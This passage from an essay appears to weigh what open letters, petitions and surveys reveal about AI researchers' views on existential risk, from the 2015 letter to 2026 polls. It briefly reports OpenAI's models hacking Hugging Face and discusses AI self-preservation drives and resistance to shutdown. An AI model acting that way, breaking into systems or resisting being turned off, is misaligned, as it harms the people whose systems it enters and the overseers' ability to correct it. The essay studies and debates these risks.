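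A person could sign this letter without believing that AI might ever kill anyone, so a signature is little evidence of the signatory's views on existential risk. LeCun signed it, and he need not have changed his mind by 2016, when he told Quora readers that people would have to be very stupid to let such a threat develop. Bengio signed it too, and by the March 2015 issue of Popular Science he was complaining about fear-mongering.

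Selman, who had helped to organise the conference, told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the public and to raise more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software that might break the law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. He thought superintelligence was a job for "a few people", and compared them to theoretical physicists who calculate the effects of some cosmic cataclysm out of pure curiosity. He also showed some sympathy with the credential objection that his own name had helped to answer, saying that people with 20 or 30 years in the field understood the problem of complexity a little better than newcomers did.

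Krakovna, speaking for the institute, told the magazine that the letter was meant to show that AI researchers were responsible people who wanted to build beneficial machines. Nearly every AI researcher could agree with that message, which helps explain why so many signed.

### Scott Alexander's list

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist with a widely read blog, tried a different method in May 2015. He searched for eminent AI researchers who had said something alarming and published their statements. His list has ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and Irving Good. He made it because he was annoyed that the demand for credentials kept rising. When he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him to come back when someone other than internet crackpots believed in it. After Hawking, Musk and Gates had spoken up, people said that the real experts did not agree.

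Two days later, Krakovna (2015) recommended the list on the institute's website, in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, as an answer to the media's focus on Musk, Hawking and Gates. She quoted Alexander's criteria, which required each researcher to be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist in industry. Each also had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". A *singularity* here means a point at which machines begin to improve themselves very fast.

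The "and/or" matters because someone can expect a singularity without fearing it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who is on the list, predicted that machines would take over from humans and welcomed it. Others were worried. David McAllester, whose research had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, thought that machines able to design better versions of themselves would create an extremely dangerous situation.

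Besides Russell, the list includes several more counterexamples to Brooks's later remark that the people who warned of an existential threat did not work in AI. But Alexander had picked these researchers because they were concerned, so their number does not show how common such concern was. Krakovna overlooked this when she concluded that AI researchers agree that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". Her conclusion may well have been true in 2015, but a dozen hand-picked people could not establish it.

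Alexander's account of the two camps weakens the list as support for the physicists. He thought the sceptics and the believers largely agreed that a few bright people should start work on the problem, and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. If he was right, the researchers he named gave credible support to a modest research programme. But they had said different things about how likely a catastrophe was, and several had given no figure.

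### The Luddite exchange

In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a report accusing the campaigners of "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied on 24 December in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*.

They relied heavily on signatures, writing that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda in two open letters, the January letter and a July letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They added that Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had both said that superhuman machines could cause trouble, and that if such people were Luddites then "the word has lost its meaning". They also argued that Atkinson had no reason to fear for the field's funding, because money had poured into AI during two years of public argument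 about its dangers.

The signatures are a good answer to the charge of Luddism. The letter praised AI and asked for more research on it, and its signatories included the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who could not plausibly be called a Luddite. Russell and Tegmark's use of the word "thousands" is less well supported, at least for the January letter, because the magazine that printed it did not count how many of the signatories were AI researchers.

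Atkinson had also written that superhuman AI was "a long, long way off" and that research on keeping it safe was unnecessary. The signatures are evidence against only the second claim, since they show that many specialists thought safety research worth doing. They do not show that those specialists expected superhuman AI soon or thought it could end humanity, and a signature on the July letter shows only what someone thought about weapons. Russell and Tegmark also gave an argument that does not depend on who signed. They wrote that the hardest questions may take decades to answer, so researchers should start on them before anyone needs the answers.

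Atkinson was not persuaded. In January 2016 his think tank gave its annual Luddite Award to those who warned of an AI apocalypse.

Russell and Tegmark also assured readers that the movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research". People who signed in 2015 could reasonably have believed that. The institute has since called for a pause and then a ban, so it would be wrong to count the 2015 signatories as supporters of its later campaigns unless they signed again.

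### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the institute published a far more demanding letter, which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time of the first reports, according to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. They included Bengio, Russell and Hopfield. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, and their names appeared in more of the headlines.

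Pranksters forged some of the early signatures, including those of the Chinese president Xi Jinping and LeCun. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he had not signed and that he disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute removed the false names and began to check new ones more carefully. The mistake came out within hours because LeCun was famous, but a little-known professor might not have noticed for weeks.

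The institute also borrowed authority by citing, in the letter's first footnote, a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several colleagues. Bender objected at once. She agreed that the companies were in an out-of-control race, but not that anyone was building a "digital mind". She was worried about misinformation, oppression, the environment and the concentration of power, and none of the concerns in her paper was about AI becoming too powerful. A reader who saw her work in the first footnote could easily have supposed that she supported the letter, although it is legitimate to cite a paper for one point and reject the rest of it.

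For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked signatories what they had meant. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly all the early signatories at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. They report that the institute had personally approached top researchers and collected hundreds of signatures weeks before it published the letter.

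Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, an eminent computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, then a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One person, who asked for anonymity, had not read the whole letter.

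The signatories wanted the letter to be noticed, but they had different audiences in mind. Peter Reiner, a professor in a psychiatry department, thought it would give companies an excuse to be cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference when a thousand signatures would not. Others wanted to reach the general public. When student interviewers asked the signatories what frightened them, they mostly talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main fear was extinction. He argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

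The study is small, and the students wrote it for a university course without peer review. Signatories with doubts may have been more eager to explain themselves, which would make the group look more divided than it was. The study also didn't cover researchers who declined to sign. But Vardi's answer alone shows that a distinguished scientist may sign a text he mostly rejects, and people who counted the signatures couldn't have known this.

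The respondents did agree that AI companies were moving too fast, and the letter represented them fairly on that point. Some also accepted part of the reasoning behind the fear of extinction without sharing the fear. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, explained that a system will optimise whatever objective its designers specify, and that they may not have specified what they want. Hawking had made the same point with his anthill analogy.

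### A statement about extinction

Two months later a different organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a single sentence of 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The centre is a non-profit in San Francisco, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, is a machine-learning researcher rather than a physicist.

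The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* labels nearly every signatory as one of its "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", so a reader who cares about credentials can ignore the second group. Hinton and Bengio head the list. Tegmark, who appears about a hundredth, is labeled an AI scientist, while Rees and Aguirre are labeled other notable figures. This fits their work in 2023, since Tegmark had moved into machine learning and the other two had not. But the labels are rough. Lex Fridman, who is best known for his podcast but also does research at MIT, is listed as an AI scientist, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is not.

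This statement answers the credential objection much better than the 2015 letter because it uses the word "extinction". A researcher who thought the idea absurd would have had trouble signing it. Selman signed, although eight years earlier he had said that superintelligence did not much worry him and his colleagues. He may have changed his mind as the technology improved, or he may have thought that signing committed him to very little. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent can sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50 per cent.

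Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, two days after the statement appeared, that he had signed it without believing that AI could cause human extinction. He had been thinking about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and put AI in the same category, as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". The headlines about extinction surprised him. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and decided that he should stop signing group statements.

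Schneier had some reason to read the sentence as he did. Many people who worry about pandemics and nuclear war do not expect either to kill everyone, so the second half of the sentence suggests a smaller danger than the first. The centre wanted a text short enough for people with different opinions to accept, and his reading shows that it gave up precision to get one. He was listed as a notable figure, not as an AI scientist, but nothing suggests that AI scientists read the sentence more strictly.

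Schneier also quoted Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off and would need a major scientific advance. The three did not report asking the signatories, so this was a guess. Such a belief is compatible with the statement anyway, because a distant danger can still deserve priority.

### The British counter-letter

People who think the danger is exaggerated have also collected signatures. In July 2023 the British Computer Society, the UK's professional body for information technology, published an open letter signed by more than 1,370 people. Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*, reports that most signatories were based in Britain and that they included company founders, chief executives and academics. The signatories declared that AI is "not an existential threat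 to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it.

The society's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the letter showed that "the tech community" did not believe in a nightmare of evil robot overlords. This repeats Krakovna's mistake in the opposite direction, because his organisation had written and circulated the text, and the people who liked it had signed. Someone who fears that governments and companies will make the wrong decisions could also accept the second half of the sentence and still be frightened.

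The society also had an interest, because it wanted licensed professionals to create and manage AI, and a body that sets standards for professionals would gain from that. Goldman's test about interests therefore applies to the society as well as to the risk institutes.

By the summer of 2023, letters on each side of the dispute over AI risk had gathered more than a thousand signatures. Suppose, for simplicity, that 20,000 people in the world were qualified to judge, that 1,100 of them had signed a letter expressing worry and 1,370 a letter opposing that view, and that nobody had signed both. Nearly 88 per cent would have signed neither. The worried share could then be anything from about 5.5 to 93 per cent, and more signatures on either side would narrow the range only slowly.

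### The statement of 2025 and the employees' letter of 2026

In October 2025 Tegmark's institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 800 people signed before the launch, and the total passed 100,000 by the end of the year. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The institute had also turned to celebrities again. The signatories included Prince Harry, former Donald Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

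Prince Harry's signature is some evidence about public support, which a ban on superintelligence would need, but it is no evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous. Bannon and Rice both signed, which shows that a ban appeals to people who agree on little else.

By July 2026 employees of AI companies were organising for themselves. Metz and Ghaffary (2026), in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, report that staff at nearly a dozen firms had signed a petition that employees had circulated. The petition came out days after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that there was "a real risk" of progress advancing faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an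 international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of progress.

Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the petition had 1,134 signatures at launch. The signatories included the former physicists Amodei and Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, added a comment comparing the race to build self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

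The signatories wanted a slowdown to be an option, and Stan stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Some reporters missed the distinction, as others had in 2015. Gold (2026) opened *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* by reporting that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development.

The petition is unusual in that people could estimate what share of the relevant group had signed. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who took the numbers of staff from the networking site LinkedIn:

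| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google's AI staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

It would also be wrong to say that 96 per cent of the staff refused. The figures include people in sales and accounts, many may never have seen the petition, and some may have agreed with it but preferred to keep quiet at work. The difference between companies is easier to interpret. Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign as Google's, but the two groups know much the same things about AI, so the gap does not come from a difference in technical knowledge. A company that talks a great deal about danger may attract worried people, worry the people it has, or just make signing easier.

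### What a signature shows

Petition organisers have to choose between strong wording and a long list of signatories. thezvi, who supports the 2026 petition, praises it for making the most of this trade-off. Its drafters wrote about "pacing" AI instead of pausing it, and did not spell out the threat to human survival. As thezvi says, this let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. That is sensible politics, but it means nobody can assume that all 1,134 signatories believe in existential risk, although some certainly do.

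The wording matters a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an organiser writes to 100 AI researchers, 30 of whom believe that AI poses a serious existential risk.

| What the text says (invented figures) | Believers who sign | Others who sign | Total | Share of signatories who believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be safe and beneficial | 24 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 66 | 36% |
| AI may well cause human extinction | 18 of 30 | 3 of 70 | 21 | 86% |

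The mild text gets three times as many signatures as the strong one. But a researcher who signs the mild text is only slightly more likely to be a believer than any other researcher, 36 per cent against 30, while one who signs the strong text is 86 per cent likely to be a believer. The 2015 letter resembles the first row. The extinction statement is somewhere between the two, and Schneier belongs in the "others" column.

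Even with the strong text, the public can't tell how many of the 100 researchers believe in the risk unless the organiser also says how many people he asked and how many refused. Organisers seldom publish these figures. If Tegmark's institute had reported in 2023 that it had approached 500 AI researchers and 300 had signed, the public would have learned far more than it could from a list of names. Without such figures, the public has to rely on representative samples of researchers.

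It is also hard to tell why a researcher did not sign a letter. Hinton signed neither the pause letter nor another one that spring. He was preparing to leave Google, and said afterwards that he had not wanted to criticise the company in public while he worked there, but a reader at the time might have concluded that he was unconcerned.

Signatories also influence one another. Baeza-Yates told Struckman and Kupiec that he expected the pause letter to have an effect because of who its main signatories were. That is a good reason to sign for someone who wants to change policy, but Goldman's rule about independence implies that it gives a listener little reason to count his name as a separate judgement about the risk.

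Take the listener who starts at odds of 1 to 9, or 10 per cent, and suppose that each independent expert who raises the alarm doubles the odds. Ten experts sign a warning. If all ten had studied the question separately, the odds would double ten times:

(1/9) × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/9

That is over 99 per cent. Now suppose that two of them studied the question and the other eight signed because they admired those two, and would have done so whether or not the danger was real. The odds double only twice:

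(1/9) × 2² = 4/9

The listener should then stop at about 31 per cent. The list of names looks the same in both cases. Real signatories fall between these extremes, because most have given the subject some thought and have also noticed who else signed. They go to the same conferences and read the same papers, so even those who never discuss the letter with each other may share a mistake.

Some organisers have a different purpose that does not depend on independence. The Center for AI Safety says it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave much the same reason for signing in 2026. A fact is *common knowledge* when everybody in a group knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. If fifty researchers in a company are privately worried but each supposes the others are not, they may all keep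 quiet. A public list can end that silence even if it contains no new information about AI.

Silence of this kind was a real problem in 2014. The letters probably did much to remove the subject's stigma, which made each new signature weaker evidence. An AI researcher who warned of extinction in 2014 risked the goodwill of colleagues, whereas an Anthropic employee who signed in July 2026 was agreeing with the chief executive. The employee may be just as sincere and much better informed, but an outsider has less reason to be sure of it.

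## What surveys of AI researchers show

Unlike a list of signatures, a survey can show how common a belief is among AI researchers if it reaches a representative sample and its questions are about that belief. Researchers have run such surveys since 2012, and people on both sides have cited them as proof that the field shares their view.

### The survey that Bostrom cited

Bostrom and a colleague sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and Bostrom used the answers in *Superintelligence*. Three were attendees of conferences on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on human-level AI, and members of a Greek AI association. The fourth group, the hundred most-cited living AI researchers, matters most here because its members clearly worked in AI. Twenty-nine of them replied.

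Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised these researchers' answers in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. They expected high-level machine intelligence (AI that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person) this century, and superintelligence within a few decades after that. On average, they gave a 20 per cent probability to an "extremely good" effect on humanity, 40 per cent to "on balance good", 19 per cent to neutral, 13 per cent to "on balance bad" and 8 per cent to existential catastrophe.

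Sceptics could point out that these researchers thought a good outcome about three times as likely as a bad one, while people warning about AI risk could cite the 8 per cent figure. Physicists at Brookhaven had argued over whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 was acceptable. The 8 per cent figure is 800 times as high, though it was a guess rather than a limit calculated from evidence.

With only 29 replies, the average is also a poor guide to what a typical respondent thought. If four people had answered 50 per cent and the other 25 had answered just over 1 per cent, the average would still have been 8 per cent. The average for the two bad outcomes together was 21 per cent among the most-cited researchers, but about one in three across all four groups. Those groups included people who went to conferences on human-level AI, and so had already decided that the subject deserved their time.

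### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought Bostrom's surveys were a poor basis for alarm and carried out one of his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows. Fellows are researchers who have made important contributions, usually over at least ten years. Eighty of them replied, or 41 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. (AI Impacts is a research group that also runs large surveys of its own.)

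Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The fellows chose among four answers:

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

That September he published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under the title "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which let him count 92.5 per cent of the fellows as unworried. By 2019 the article had a milder title, to the effect that most experts thought AI was less of a threat than readers might think.

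Dafoe and Russell, two of the people Etzioni was arguing against, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as unconcerned. Bostrom would have counted as unconcerned too, because he thought superintelligence would probably take longer than the respondents to his own survey expected. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could equally well have written that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

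The two questionnaires could give opposite headlines from the same views. An imaginary fellow might think there is a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and an even chance within 45, and a 20 per cent chance that it would be disastrous. She can answer Etzioni's question only with "more than 25 years", which his article presents as reassuring. On Bostrom's questionnaire she can give both the even chance and the 20 per cent, and his readers find those answers worrying.

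Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, but they also chose their numbers to suit their case. They wrote that more than half of Bostrom's top-cited respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. "On balance bad" might describe a world with higher unemployment and more surveillance, which is far from extinction. "More than half" of the 29 respondents may also mean only fifteen people. The note under the article described Dafoe as a political scientist at Yale. He was also a research associate of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which mentioned this when it announced the reply.

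In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought scientists should settle claims about AI risk with data. His disagreement with Russell was narrower than the titles suggested, since he told Inverse that dangerous AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years. They mostly disagreed about whether anyone needed to start now, which the poll had not covered.

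### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys that ask about the danger of AI. Katja Grace, who has led all of them, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they took place in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the survey's main results.

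The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. One question concerned the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the wording from the 2023 survey. This wording is close to the usual definition of existential risk, so someone can give a high probability while expecting people to survive but lose control of their future.

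In 2024 the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. AI Impacts also asked two other versions of the question. Across all three, 51 per cent of respondents gave an answer of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

The median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent a year later, but this exaggerates the change in researchers' fear. People asked for a probability like this tend to give a round number such as 5 or 10, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once more than half of them answer 10 or higher. In 2023 that share was already not far below half. The mean, which moves more gradually, rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

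AI Impacts' wording also affected the answers. In 2023, IFLScience reported, between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, depending on the version of the question. Only 38 per cent did so when they divided 100 per cent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The group asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI gave a median of 10 per cent, twice the 5 per cent median for AI disasters of any kind. These answers are inconsistent, because the broader question includes every disaster covered by the narrower one. Mentioning a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. The figures show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the difference between 5 and 10 per cent means little.

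In 2023, 68 per cent of surveyed AI researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In 2024, researchers were split over what pace of development over the next five years would make them most hopeful, with 34 per cent choosing a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. But 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety.

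### Whether the warners were outliers

AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, and 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences replied. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent. The typical respondent agreed with Hawking that full AI could end the human race. Brooks said in 2017 that the people who called AI an existential threat did not work in AI. It would have been more defensible to say that few AI researchers expected AI to end the human race, or that few talked about the possibility in public.

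Sceptics can object that nine out of ten people ignored the 2024 survey, and that worried researchers may have been keener to answer it. Some simple algebra shows how much this could matter. Suppose that worried researchers, those who put the risk at 10 per cent or more, were *k* times as likely to reply as the rest. Since they made up 51 per cent of the replies, their true share of the field is

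w = 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49k)

If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to reply, they make up 34 per cent of everyone invited. If they were five times as likely, they make up 17 per cent. For the share to be below 10 per cent, they would have to be nearly ten times as likely to reply, which would be a very large bias for a long questionnaire mostly about when machines will be able to do various tasks. A check for bias in the 2023 survey found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. However, it could compare groups only by characteristics known for everyone invited, and it was not known how worried the people who didn't reply were.

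A self-selected audience can differ far more from the field. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, people answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began. Their mean was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People who work on existential risk are also more worried than most AI researchers. In a February 2026 survey of 59 of them, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. The view that catastrophe is a serious possibility is therefore near the middle of opinion among AI researchers, but believing it more likely than not is well outside the mainstream.

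Researchers' answers also depend on whether the question mentions extinction. Portfolio reports a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, compared with 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The figures are compatible, because a person may think a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about forged videos, which already exist. Fewer researchers therefore emphasised catastrophe, as the people warning about it did, than considered it possible.

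Newer studies also find concern, but they cover different groups and different dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 AI experts answered the same questions over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing what the others said. They judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so the results provide very little evidence about extinction. The experts' final answers were also not independent, because they could revise them after seeing each other's.

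The most recent poll is by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another third thought it somewhat plausible, and only 8 per cent thought it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to have a good effect in the long run. The poll is too small to show whether opinion had changed since 2024, but it found much the same mixture of hope and alarm.

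The surveys are strong evidence against one version of the credential objection, that anyone who understood AI would dismiss the danger, because thousands of people who understand AI don't dismiss it. But the surveys can't show that the warning is right, because only part of an answer like "10 per cent" comes from knowing machine learning. A sceptic can fairly ask the half of the field who answered 10 or more how they know, just as Hawking would have been right to ask if half had answered "zero".

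### How well the experts know the arguments

Some ML researchers may dismiss the danger of AI because they have examined the argument for it and found it weak, and others because they have never encountered the argument. Field tried to distinguish these groups with a survey. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading ML conference, and about a tenth replied. He asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

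One of the safety terms in Field's survey was *instrumental convergence*, the usual name for the Omohundro argument that Hawking had cited on Reddit. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had at most heard of the term, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. A third had at most heard of the *alignment problem*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people value. Every respondent knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms.

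The test partly measures vocabulary. Someone can understand that a machine might resist being switched off without knowing the term *instrumental convergence*, and 51 per cent of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Field also chose *coherent extrapolated volition*, a 2004 proposal for what an AI should aim at, as one of his four safety terms, though a person could follow current safety research closely without ever needing it.

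Respondents who knew the safety terms were slightly less likely to dismiss the danger. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The gap was wider on the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Of those who knew *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But only about 25 people knew the term, so the 15 per cent is about four people.

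Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. His data fit this explanation, but they also fit the opposite one, that people who are already worried read about the danger. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from an AI risk fellowship that he also took part in, and they would score high on both familiarity and concern under either explanation. He also had people read short texts about AI, which barely changed their opinions. This is some evidence that a lack of information is not the main cause, although a few paragraphs are a weak test.

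Some of his results also support the sceptics. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about the machine-learning terms than the others. Engineers and researchers in industry were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. But the answers from the whole sample could support either Etzioni's view or Russell's, since 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate them.

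### Whether knowing machine learning helps with forecasting

Even a perfect survey shows only what researchers think, and Muehlhauser doubted in his article that their forecasts deserved much trust. He pointed out that AI scientists are experts at building systems, not at long-term forecasting. He also cited a review of more than 1,000 old technology forecasts, in which trend lines and statistical models tended to do better than expert opinion. These methods are hard to apply to human-level AI, because it may depend on ideas as well as faster chips. He concluded that people should distrust anyone who was sure that human-level AI was either close or far away.

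Researchers' own forecasts have moved a long way since then. In each AI Impacts survey, respondents estimated when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Survey | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

When good forecasters learn something new, they should be about as likely to move a predicted date later as earlier. All three changes here were to an earlier date, which suggests that the field kept underestimating how fast AI would improve. But with only three changes, this would happen by chance one time in eight even if each were equally likely to go either way.

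In 2024 the researchers also estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and gave a 50% chance of this by 2098. That is 56 years after the date in the table, even though a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. People with a settled view of the future of AI would not give such different answers to such similar questions, so these dates are probably closer to first impressions than to measurements.

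The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has compared AI experts with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, FRI asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for numerical predictions about AI, then scores them as the results come in. These scores provide the kind of track record that Goldman wanted, which did not exist when Hawking and Ng disagreed.

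In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups argued for months but hardly changed their estimates. The experts may be exaggerating the danger, since the people with the best forecasting records thought it about eight times less likely. Many of the experts also came from circles already concerned about existential risk.

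By 2025 the institute could check some of the shorter-range predictions. Participants had estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year. The experts put it at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Knowledge of AI helped, since the experts had thought the event nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had, but both groups had erred by thinking it very unlikely.

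FRI now also collects forecasts from a regular panel of AI experts and compares them with the public's. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 per cent.

People at the leading AI companies expect more progress than other experts. The median member of FRI's panel expects much less than the heads of those companies do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a similar division when they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical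 than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased systems, but they also have a financial interest in rapid progress. The AI Impacts surveys probably include too few of them, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences the organisers recruit from. A survey that reached more of them would probably produce earlier dates.

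So Ng and LeCun had some advantage over Hawking in predicting what AI would be able to do in the next few years, but it was smaller than people who raise the credential objection suppose, and experts with that advantage have mostly underestimated progress. This doesn't show that they have also underestimated the danger, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare but doesn't show what a superintelligent machine would do. When the institute checked its 2022 participants, it found no clear link between the accuracy of their short-run forecasts and how likely they thought extinction was, and the best forecasters were divided on whether to worry.

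## The 2023 Munk debate

The debate, held before an audience in Toronto on 22 June 2023, reflected a disagreement that surveys had found among AI researchers. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, LeCun and Mitchell against. Bengio had complained of fear-mongering in 2015 but had recently changed his mind.

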